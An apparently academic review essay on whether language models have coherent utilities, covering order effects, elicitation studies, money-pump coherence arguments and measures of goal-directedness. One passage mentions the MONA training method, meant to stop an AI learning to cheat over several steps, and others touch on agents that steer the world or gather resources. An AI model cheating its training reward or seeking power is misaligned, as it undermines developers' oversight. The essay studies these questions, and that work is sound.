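"Utility Engineering" tested whether context changed a model's utilities. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and the option labels, and placed the questions after long records of software work. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals, though outcomes of similar value could still have switched order. The researchers did expect utilities to change when they told a model to answer as a particular politician. The correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. They treated each simulated politician as a separate agent with its own utility function, so they didn't count these differences as incoherence. They assumed that a record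 of software work, however, didn't create a new agent.

### When the answer depends on the order of the options

GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. When they raised the sum to $10,000, the model chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered the sum to $1,000, the model chose the car in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when it had no clear preference. Averaging over the two orders turns either pattern into a 50 percent preference for each option.

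A tester could also count the reversal as a contradiction, or make the position of an option part of the outcome. Suppose a tester asks our assistant about each pair of its three jobs in both orders. The six answers can come out in 64 ways:

| How the tester treats the order of the options | Patterns that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Order is irrelevant, and a reversal is a contradiction | 6 | 9.4% |
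| Order is irrelevant, and a reversal shows indifference | 26 | 40.6% |
| Order is part of the outcome | 62 | 96.9% |

An assistant that always picks the first job fails under the first rule. It passes under the second because it counts as indifferent, and under the third because it counts as preferring whatever comes first. The third rule excludes only the two patterns in which the assistant's choices form the same cycle in both orders. If the outcome also includes the wording, and no two questions share a wording, all 64 patterns pass.

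Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging on the ground that the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices much better. They could add that an agent that cares about cars and money has no reason to care which is listed first, and that experimenters who study people average over order for the same reason. This is a good argument for leaving order out of the outcomes, but a weaker one for treating every reversal as indifference. Suppose GPT-4o preferred $3,100 to $3,000 but still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car. It would then lack a preference between the money and the car without being indifferent. The published example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or merely lacks a preference.

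### Do the rankings motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the elicitation with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were saving various numbers of people of a given religion or nationality, saving animals of a given species, and adopting political policies. For each model and domain, they fitted utilities to the choices from 95 percent of the pairs of outcomes and used them to predict the choices from the other 5 percent. The mean accuracy was 0.944, with a range of 0.889 to 1 across the 28 combinations of model and domain.

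Simple rules account for some of this accuracy. Within a religion, nationality or species, the models almost always assigned a higher utility to saving more lives. In the religion domain, where accuracy was highest, every model's top three outcomes saved 1,000 people and its bottom three saved one person. A rule that only counted lives would predict many of these choices.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked for essays, abstracts of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a contest and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two texts without seeing the promise. The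 researchers made 8,400 such comparisons, and more than half ended in a tie. They also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality:

| Comparison | How often the first version won, ignoring ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to make an effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
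| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The exhortation had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but promising a highly ranked outcome had no clear effect in any of them. A larger gap in utility between the two promised outcomes didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome were no better than ordinary texts written without the exhortation, so the models had room to improve.

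If effort doesn't lower its utility, a utility maximizer should try as hard to save one person as to save a thousand. The fitted utilities also have an arbitrary zero point, so they don't show whether an outcome is better than losing the contest. But these two points don't explain all the results. Several models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion among the worst policies, and a model that opposed such a ban should have tried to lose when the ban was the prize. Zhou and Ackerman found no significant trend in the policy domain or any other. A model that valued saving 1,000 people should also have written better for that prize than for no stated prize.

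A different description of the outcomes could make the models' behavior coherent. In the survey, the outcome is that 1,000 people survive, while in the contest it is that a sponsor mentioned in the prompt promises to save them. A model that treats the contest as fiction has no reason to let the promise affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman could answer that harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of contest and did lower the quality of the work. That is some evidence that the models took account of the promises, though they may simply have learned to do worse work on harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking shouldn't be taken as evidence of something that motivates the model elsewhere. They didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

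### Two ways of asking for a price

A test can also compare answers to different kinds of question. Some recommendation systems ask a language model how much a customer would pay for each product, then rank the products by the answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether such answers fit a single utility function. The models estimated what an imagined customer, who might say that a low fare is the main priority, would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

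One question asked for the highest price the customer would pay for an item. The other presented two items with listed prices and asked how much to raise or lower the second price to make the customer indifferent between them. The test assumes that an offer is worth the item's dollar value minus its price, which economists call quasi-linear utility. If a model says the customer would pay at most $400 for flight X and $460 for flight Y, and the flights cost $300 and $340, then X leaves a gain of $100 and Y a gain of $120. The model should therefore answer the second question by raising Y's price by $20. If it instead lowers Y's price by $10, no pair of dollar values fits all its answers, because its answers to the first question favor Y and its answer to the second favors X.

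Ford and colleagues wrote three customer descriptions for each type of product (flights, apartments and hotels) and allowed a separate utility function for each of the nine descriptions. They asked each of six models 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times, and compared the average answers. All six models failed. For five of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no utility function fit any of the nine sets of answers. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no utility function fit four of the nine sets. With the best-fitting dollar values, the typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels.

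Answers to the two kinds of question clearly differed in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 13 percent, they favored opposite offers. Answers to the second kind of question were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. If Y comes out $20 ahead of X, and Z $30 ahead of Y, Z should come out $50 ahead of X, but the answers didn't always add up this way. Breaking a comparison into more steps tended to increase the mismatch. In four examples, GPT-OSS 120B's average error grew from 8 percent of the price with two steps to 36 percent with sixteen.

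A consistent customer can also fail this test if money matters more to them as they run out of it. Suppose a customer with $1,000 has a utility equal to the quality of the hotel plus the natural logarithm of the money left over. The customer would pay at most $300 for a basic hotel and $600 for a good one, which makes their qualities ln(1,000/700) and ln(1,000/400). If the basic hotel costs $100 and the good one $480, the apparent gains are $200 and $120, so the test expects the customer to choose the basic hotel. But the utilities are

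ln(1,000/700 × 900) ≈ ln(1,286) for the basic hotel, and

ln(1,000/400 × 520) = ln(1,300) for the good one.

The customer prefers the good hotel, and the test records a contradiction.

Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes such cases. The assumption may account for part of the error for hotels, which cost up to $1,000 a night. It is less likely to explain the opposite recommendations, because 12 of the 19 across the six models concerned flights, where most customers would have plenty of money left.

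If an item's value could depend on the kind of question, the two kinds would no longer disagree. With only the first kind, no answers could fail the test, because each item's value would be its average answer. The researchers can best defend comparing the two kinds on practical grounds: both are supposed to measure the same customer's preferences, and a company that uses the answers to choose a flight will choose differently depending on which question it asked.

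### Preferences in token probabilities

A language model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then draws one at random. If u(i) is the score of token i, the probability of drawing it is

exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a random utility model with the scores as utilities. With open-weight models, researchers can therefore read the utilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

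But the formula fits every model that draws tokens in this way, whatever the model writes. If a model answers a question about investments with "banana", then "banana" had a high utility. As with Shah's construction, the formula alone rules out no behavior, so a test needs assumptions about which scores should stay the same from one prompt to another.

Buchanan and Foster chose these assumptions for investment decisions. Each option was a portfolio for the year, described only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They tested 12 models that answered with a single letter and no prior reasoning, and scored them from 0 to 1 on six conditions:

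| Condition | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758–1 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal probability | 0–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857–1 |
| Continuity | Switch preference somewhere between a better and a worse portfolio | 1 for all |
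| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122–0.920 |

The low scores for reflexivity come from the same habit that Mazeika and colleagues found. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, which corresponds to giving one of two identical portfolios a probability of about 99.95 percent. Mazeika and colleagues read this behavior as expressing indifference, but in this test it counts as a violation. An indifferent agent has to pick something, and always picking the first option is a harmless way to do it. Buchanan and Foster agree that it has no economic cost when the portfolios are identical.

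For most of the other conditions, they removed the effect of position by averaging the two orders. Averaging can make a model look more coherent than its individual choices are. Suppose being first adds 3 to a portfolio's score, and being the better portfolio adds 1. When the better portfolio comes first, it leads by 4. When the better portfolio comes second, the worse one leads by 2, and the model picks the worse one 88 percent of the time. The corrected difference is (4 − 2)/2 = 1 in favor of the better portfolio, so after averaging, the model satisfies monotonicity perfectly. Buchanan and Foster report that the models' actual choices changed with position only when the options were nearly equal in value.

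The scores for irrelevant alternatives depend on the menu in a similar way. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, which means that its odds of choosing portfolio X over portfolio Y changed by a factor of about 15 when the researchers added a portfolio Z that was worse than both. This isn't a violation if "portfolio X when Z is also on offer" is a separate outcome. Buchanan and Foster would presumably reply that an investor receives the same return from X whether or not Z is on offer, so a change in the odds can't serve any interest the investor has.

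The continuity score excludes very little, because it requires only that the model prefer the reference portfolio at some tested points and the alternative at others. Even a sudden jump from strong dislike to strong preference passes. Andrews notes more generally that continuity conditions rule nothing out when the collection of options is finite.

Within these limits, the models' choices fit a simple utility function fairly well. It equals expected return minus β times the sum of the squares of the expected return and the standard deviation, all in percentage points, where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. An agent with this utility function prefers a portfolio with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 35 percent to one with 5 and 10 percent if β is below 7/1,244 ≈ 0.0056. Qwen 3 8B, at 0.003, would therefore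 take the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.011, the safer one, though both are coherent by this measure.

### Does a frightened model have different preferences?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Some questions stated a clear goal. For others, which left the goal open, they checked only whether the answers were consistent with each other. They scored models by the share of decisions that satisfied the axioms, and models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that don't reason first often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that economic studies of such models lack a foundation.

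Buchanan and Foster's models didn't reason before answering either, yet they rarely produced cycles and always favored the dominant portfolio. The two results needn't conflict, because Buchanan and Foster described each option by two numbers and averaged out the effect of position, which left the models fewer ways to fail.

Tak and colleagues also induced emotions, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activations. Both methods lowered the scores modestly, and stronger interventions lowered them more. The researchers consider two explanations from research on people: emotion may disrupt reasoning and make choices inconsistent, or it may change what a person wants and leave the new preferences consistent.

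Whether a utility function fits a model's choices can depend on whether the tester pools answers from different conditions. Without an induced emotion, a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, nearly always took the option with the higher average payoff, so it would choose a 10 percent chance of $100 over a certain $5. With fear described in the prompt, it almost never gambled, so it would take the $5. Set u($0) = 0. The first choice requires 0.1 × u($100) to be greater than u($5), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no single utility function of money fits both. Tak and colleagues instead fitted separate preferences to each emotional condition. They could defend this by comparing the model with a person whose tastes change with mood, but the test then no longer excludes a model whose willingness to take risks depends on a single word in the prompt.

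The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning to a bet with an unknown chance. People do this too, and economists call it ambiguity aversion. But a single such choice fits expected utility if the model believes the unknown chance is below 50 percent, so it counts as a violation only if the tester also restricts the model's beliefs.

### Turning contradictions into a score

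The representation theorems Andrews recommends for scoring models include Afriat's theorem about purchases, a theorem about probabilities, and a theorem about probabilities and utilities together.

The theorem about probabilities comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that it will rain in Boston tomorrow and a 50 percent chance that it won't. A bettor can sell the model two bets, one on rain for 30 cents and one on no rain for 25 cents, each paying 50 cents if it wins. The model pays 55 cents and gets back 50 whether or not it rains. Andrews would score the model by the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked, which here is 5 cents, counting each bet's 50-cent payout as its stake. De Finetti proved that this loss is zero if and only if the model's answers fit some probability distribution.

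The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers investments that pay off in different states of the world. Suppose the assistant has $7 a week for tickets that pay $1 if it is sunny on Sunday and tickets that pay $1 if it rains:

| Week | Price of a sun ticket | Price of a rain ticket | Sun tickets bought | Rain tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | 2 | 5 |

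These purchases satisfy GARP because the assistant couldn't have afforded its week 2 bundle in week 1, although it could have afforded its week 1 bundle in week 2. But no concave utility function with fixed beliefs about the weather fits both weeks. In week 2 the assistant bought more rain tickets than sun tickets at equal prices, so if it is cautious about risk, it must consider rain at least as likely as sun. In week 1 it bought more sun tickets than rain tickets even though sun tickets cost twice as much, which makes sense only if it considers sun more likely.

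The purchases contradict each other only if the agent's beliefs stayed the same. If the forecast changed between the two weeks, the purchases are reasonable. Likewise, the assistant's two probabilities for Boston conflict only if they concern the same day and rest on the same information. The theorems assume these conditions hold. Testing one role at a time addresses part of the problem, but the role itself can affect the result. Andrews cites a study by Wen (2025) in which assigning roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

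The critical cost efficiency index can equal 1, a perfect score, even when an agent's purchases violate GARP, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one the agent bought. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range prevents this with probability one, provided the agent spends its whole budget.

Because the questions need no correct answers, a developer could generate them in large numbers and use the scores as penalties in training. Andrews stresses that a model with a perfect score could still have terrible beliefs and goals, so the penalties can only supplement other kinds of training and evaluation.

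### The studies compared

The last column of the table gives one change of description that would alter each study's verdict.

| Study | Outcomes and their timing | Answers that must agree | What counts as failure | Finding | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Short texts, mostly undated | Different pairs, after averaging over option order | Cycles, or choices that the fitted utilities predict badly | Cycles below 1% in the largest models | Counting order reversals as contradictions |
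| Zhou and Ackerman | Lives saved or policies adopted, undated in the survey and after a contest in the writing tasks | Survey answers, then survey answers and effort | Poor prediction of held-out choices, or no extra effort for preferred outcomes | 94.4% of held-out choices predicted, but no extra effort | Treating a promised outcome as different from the outcome itself |
| Ford and colleagues | Items bought at a price, at the time of purchase | Two kinds of price question about one customer | Average answers that no set of dollar values fits | All six models fail | Separate values for each kind of question |
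| Buchanan and Foster | Return and risk of a portfolio over a year | Prompts with different positions and menus | Cycles, dominated choices, or effects of position and menu | Few cycles, but large effects of position and menu | Making position and menu part of the outcome |
| Tak and colleagues | Options in decision problems, such as sums of money, mostly undated | Answers within one emotional condition | Violations of the four axioms | Reasoning helps, and emotion hurts slightly | Pooling the emotional conditions |
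| Andrews (a proposal) | Events, bundles of goods, or payoffs in different states of the world | Answers within one role | Guaranteed losses or contradictory purchases | None of its own | Letting beliefs or tastes change between questions |

The models look most coherent when researchers ask one kind of question and average the answers over different ways of presenting it, and least coherent when a test compares answers to different kinds of question, or presents the same options in a different order or alongside different alternatives. A reader who compares only the studies' conclusions could mistake this difference in method for a difference between models.

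All these researchers could defend leaving order, wording and menus out of the outcomes because nobody who delegates a decision wants it to depend on these features. They could also point out that Zhou and Ackerman's utilities, unlike those in Shah's construction, predicted most of the held-out choices.

Including the order of the options can also improve prediction. If being first adds 3 to an option's score, an analyst will predict single answers better by including this bonus. Buchanan and Foster's method allows for such a bonus and then removes it, because they want to know how the model values portfolios. A company that shows its assistant each pair of jobs only once can't remove the bonus by averaging over both orders.

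## Can training or simplicity justify restricting the outcomes?

Users may want the assistant to ignore the order of the options, but that doesn't show that the assistant ignores it. A tester who leaves the order out of the outcomes assumes that the assistant doesn't care about it. If that assumption is wrong, the assistant may fail the test only because it cares about the order. People have defended such assumptions by appealing to how developers train AI systems, to resources that almost any agent can use, and to the simplicity of some goals compared with others.

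### What training rewards

In a later exchange under Shah's essay, a critic argued that Shah had misunderstood the coherence argument. The critic described an AI that pays a penny for each swap as it trades apples, bananas and cherries in a circle, and said such an AI is unlikely to exist. According to the critic, almost any training environment that grades later results gives low grades to strategies that run in circles, and evolution did much the same to animals. An AI could in principle very strongly prefer histories full of circular trades, the critic said, but training would eliminate that preference.

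One writer pointed out in reply that this adds the premise that the agent cares about results in the world. Without that premise, the agent's competence doesn't imply that it is dangerous, as with Shah's twitching robot. Training can make an agent care about results, and the writer agreed that developers already train AIs in ways that do. The writer expects powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about results, but knows of no proof that they must.

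So both sides expect training to discourage circular trades. They disagree mainly about whether the original argument included the premise. A tester has to state the premise, because the effect of training depends on what the developers grade. Suppose they grade our assistant by the job it has at five o'clock and the money it has left. If it pays a cent for each of three swaps and ends up with its original job, it scores three cents less than if it had made no swaps, so training discourages the swaps. But if the grade also includes five cents for every completed swap, the same circle scores 12 cents more than making no swaps, so training encourages it.

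Developers may also grade actions directly. A firm could train one trading agent to maximize profit, then train a second to copy it when the trade is legal and otherwise do nothing. If most profitable trades are legal, the second agent will earn nearly as much as the first, but it will distinguish legal from illegal routes to the same profit. The training method MONA scores each step by its immediate reward plus an overseer's opinion of the action, to keep an AI from learning to cheat over several steps. For agents trained in these ways, leaving actions out of the outcomes could be a mistake.

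### Situations that training never covered

Even with a record of every training grade, a tester can't always tell what to exclude from the outcomes. Suppose that in training, pressing the left button always gave the assistant a debugging task and pressing the right always gave it a translation task. An assistant that wants to debug and one that wants to press left would earn identical grades, so this training gives the tester no reason to exclude button presses from the outcomes. If the developers had often swapped the buttons, the assistant that always pressed left would have scored worse.

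Training also leaves many choices ungraded. Six jobs form 15 pairs. If the developers grade only the three comparisons among debugging, translating and the archive, the assistant can answer the other 12 in 2¹² = 4,096 ways without changing its grade. Only 120 of these fit a ranking of all six jobs. Whether the assistant's answers are among the 120 depends on how it generalizes, which a coherence test on the ungraded pairs would provide some evidence about.

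In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) thinks we might expect a system to resemble an expected utility maximizer in environments similar to its training environment, because developers optimize it there. He thinks the argument from training gives less reason to expect this in other environments.

### Do incoherent agents become coherent?

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on coherence, objects that Shah's proof is about what is possible, when the important question is what is likely. She describes three ways incoherence could lead to change: the agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent competitors may do better.

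This pressure depends on what is going on inside the agent. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the purchases came from separate preferences for gym access, better memberships and money, which the assistant weighed differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though we could also say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

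To show that the same behavior can have different causes, Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they resolve the argument.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. Grace thinks reform is more likely to make the agent value a red ball at exactly 12 blue balls than to make it want a particular sequence of red and blue purchases. If she is right, agents usually become coherent by valuing the same things more consistently. A tester who knows what an agent valued before reform would then have some reason to keep those outcomes and not add stranger ones.

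Grace concedes that an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days isn't incoherent, so it has no internal pressure to change. Its owner may still want to change it. If you refuse to buy a red ball for $13 and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you and the AI have together wasted money. This gives the tester a reason to ignore the day of the week, but that reason comes from the owner's goals and can't show that the AI already shares them. Grace also accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to a system without anything like preferences.

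An incoherent agent may have reasons against reforming itself as well as reasons for it. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor. The successor's preferences can be transitive only if they omit or reverse one of the designer's. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will then pay to exchange C for A, which the designer regards as paying to make things worse.

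### Is avoiding exploitation worth it?

The pressure to become coherent may also be weak. Grace notes that humans still violate independence in Allais's problem despite hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Bales points out that company boards face harsh market competition yet often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences (Condorcet's paradox).

Bales weighs the benefit of making an AI impossible to exploit against the effort required. The benefit is small if nobody knows the AI's preferences or can offer the necessary trades. An adversary who can do both may find it easier to lie to the AI or threaten it, and consistent preferences protect against neither. Developers could also use the same effort to make the AI better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Bales concludes that complete protection probably isn't worth the effort. He still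 expects some pressure toward coherence, especially in situations that an AI often faces and where someone might really exploit it.

Limits on computing power are more relevant to the choice of outcomes. Maximizing expected utility becomes intractable when an agent distinguishes too many possible states of the world, but it can be feasible with coarser descriptions. This gives us reason to expect an agent that maximizes expected utility exactly to do so over fairly coarse outcomes. But computing limits don't determine which coarse outcomes it uses, since it could divide the world by button presses as easily as by jobs. Bales also mentions research suggesting that many animals follow the axioms of expected utility more closely than humans do. One explanation is that more intelligent creatures make finer distinctions, which creates more opportunities for their preferences to be inconsistent.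 If so, greater intelligence could make an agent's outcome space finer and its preferences less coherent.

Even an agent that avoids exploitation might not satisfy all four axioms. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than take any gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Its preferences violate continuity. It will pay a penny to exchange such a gamble for a guarantee of A, whether the risk of C is 10 percent or one in a billion. This may be foolish, but it isn't a money pump, because the penny removes the risk of C. Thornley, who defended incomplete preferences against money pumps, goes further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* and denies that any theorem proves what the usual argument needs.

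Bales accepts that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so even if an argument from exploitation succeeded, we could predict nothing from it until we restricted the utility functions an AI might have. He suggests we could look for restrictions in current training techniques or in a tendency toward simple goals. But he also asks whether, once we know what sort of goals an AI has, expected utility theory adds much to what we could predict from the goals alone.

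### Resources as a measuring stick

A money pump works only on an agent that wants to keep its money. Wentworth, who coauthored the theorem about final states, has argued that all coherence theorems require something that works like money, which he calls a "measuring stick of utility". The agent must prefer more of it to less, all else being equal, and amounts of it must add up.

Wentworth's example is a customer who pays $3 in total to go from anchovy pizza to pepperoni, then to mushroom, and back to anchovy. As with the traveler's round trip, a utility function over the whole history of upgrades would fit this behavior, but Wentworth considers such a history a silly thing to want. The measuring stick rules out indifference, but the tester still has to decide that toppings are what the customer values besides money.

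Wentworth defends this decision on practical grounds. We worry about systems that can steer the world toward a small set of outcomes, and nearly all of them could use money or energy to do it. A system that throws these away will be less effective. Odd utility functions that permit such waste are possible, but they therefore matter less to us. Wentworth acknowledges that this argument is intuitive, not mathematical.

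To make this idea mathematical, we would have to identify resources without assuming any goals. Wentworth imagines being given a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics and asked for a program that finds all the resources in it. We usually call something a resource because agents with many different goals want it. But here we need to find the resources before we can work out which parts of the simulation are agents and what they want.

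The verdict can also depend on which resource the tester measures. Suppose that each time our assistant goes around its cycle of jobs, it uses an hour of its computing allowance but saves two kilowatt-hours of electricity. The cycle is a loss in computing time but a gain in electricity. To combine the two, the tester has to know how much computing time the assistant would give up to save a kilowatt-hour, which is already a fact about its preferences.

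Knowledge is even harder to classify. A commenter asked Wentworth about someone with no money or contacts who understands the world so well that any project they start is likely to succeed. This person would exchange understanding for resources and resources for results, with no clear line between them.

Some capable systems don't seek general resources. In the discussion under Shah's essay, a commenter observed that chess programs had become far better than people without shutting down other programs to get more computing power. A tester who measured outcomes by computing power would be assuming a goal that such a program doesn't have.

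### Penalizing complicated goals

One could penalize odd utility functions for their complexity instead of banning them. Ronny Fernandez, who extended Shah's construction to falling stones, compares two computer programs for predicting the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and picks whatever maximizes a utility function that rewards the robot's actual twitches. The second program is longer and predicts no better. A chess program's moves, by contrast, are usually easier to predict by asking what would help it win than by working through its code.

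Shah has described the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in similar terms, as a way to describe choices compactly. Suppose an assistant chooses between every pair of ten jobs. Recording the 45 answers takes 45 bits, while recording a ranking takes about 22. If one answer contradicts the ranking, identifying it takes about 5.5 more bits, so the ranking is still a good summary. Measured this way, coherence is a matter of degree, and the tester doesn't have to decide how many mistakes to allow.

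A length penalty also disfavors the function that copies a policy if the policy has no pattern. If the assistant presses one of two buttons in each of 100 situations without any pattern, a function that rewards exactly those presses needs about 100 bits. But if the assistant always presses left, "prefers the left button" is about as short as "prefers debugging". Simplicity therefore rules out long lists of special cases, but it doesn't rule out preferences about the agent's own actions.

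The length of a description depends on the language. As Fernandez notes, changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, however long the record of behavior, but that amount can matter. Suppose a preference for debugging takes 10 bits and a preference for the left button takes 20 in one language, and the lengths are reversed in another. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, the first language gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for debugging, and the second gives the same odds for the button. The tester can settle this by swapping the buttons. If each hypothesis allows for a slip one time in ten, each choice after the swap changes the odds by a factor of nine, so four choices that fit the same hypothesis outweigh either language's bias. For situations the tester can't create, the choice of language still affects the answer.

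Shah objected that this account depends on what the observer knows. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the machines want something, but they needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. One reply was that the account is also meant to cover mice, and that nobody takes it to imply that mice are dangerous. So even if the account identifies an agent's goals correctly, it doesn't establish how much damage the agent could do in pursuing them.

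### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can explain a system either by its physical workings or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They define a device as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent as a system that pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. They start with equal probabilities that a system is a device or an agent, and update them as it acts. In the most general version, a device whose description is ℓ bits long gets an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), and goals can be weighted in the same way.

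Their experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favored the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because a simple device would hardly ever get there.

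In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned toward the green one before reaching it. If agents could never change goals, the device explanation was better by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent explanation of the same moves was better by about 700 trillion to one. The list of goals matters too. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, but the list included only the balloons as goals, not "stay close to the wall."

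Researchers must also choose the size of the penalty. The length of an agent explanation includes only the goal, not the planning needed to pursue it. Orseau and colleagues warn that if the penalty for devices also includes computing time, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal twice.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that behavior can, even in principle, distinguish agents from other systems. They let the analyst choose both the goal and the environment the system is supposedly dealing with. They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some combination of the two. An analyst can therefore describe any deterministic device as a perfectly rational agent.

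Randomizing can be the best policy if the comparison includes only policies that a limited agent could follow. One example is an absent-minded driver who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. In a common version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. He therefore does better by randomizing than by following any fixed rule. A tester who knows how little an agent can remember can thus explain some random behavior that the agent would have no reason for if its memory were perfect.

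### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a utility function U, they consider agents of every level of competence. When there is a single decision, such an agent takes action d in situation s with probability

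q(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s)),

where EU(d, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is then

MEG = the highest average of [ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n)] for any β,

where n is the number of actions and the average covers the actions that the real agent takes. When there are several decisions, the terms are added up and q also takes later decisions into account.

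Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction also says 80 percent, and MEG is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, MEG is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

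If the goal is unknown, the analyst chooses target variables and looks for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. The two-button example shows how much depends on the targets. Suppose the usual and swapped arrangements are equally common:

| What the assistant does | Target: the job | Target: the button pressed | Target: the button and the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets debugging | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
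| Always presses left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the target is the job, the measure distinguishes an assistant that aims for debugging from one that always presses left. When the target includes both the button and the arrangement, every deterministic policy gets the highest score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. They avoid trivial results by leaving the system's actions out of the targets, and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. An analyst who leaves out a variable that the system's goal depends on may get a misleadingly low score.

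They tested the measure on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Scores fell as the agent acted more randomly. When they enlarged the goal region, the score for the true goal also fell, because more policies did well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, since the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and looked as if it wanted only those. The measure can therefore assign an agent a narrower goal than the one it has.

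The score also depends on the situations the agent encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to spend the rest of their time in different places. A goal that predicts behavior well in one environment may predict it poorly in another, which also limits the argument from training.

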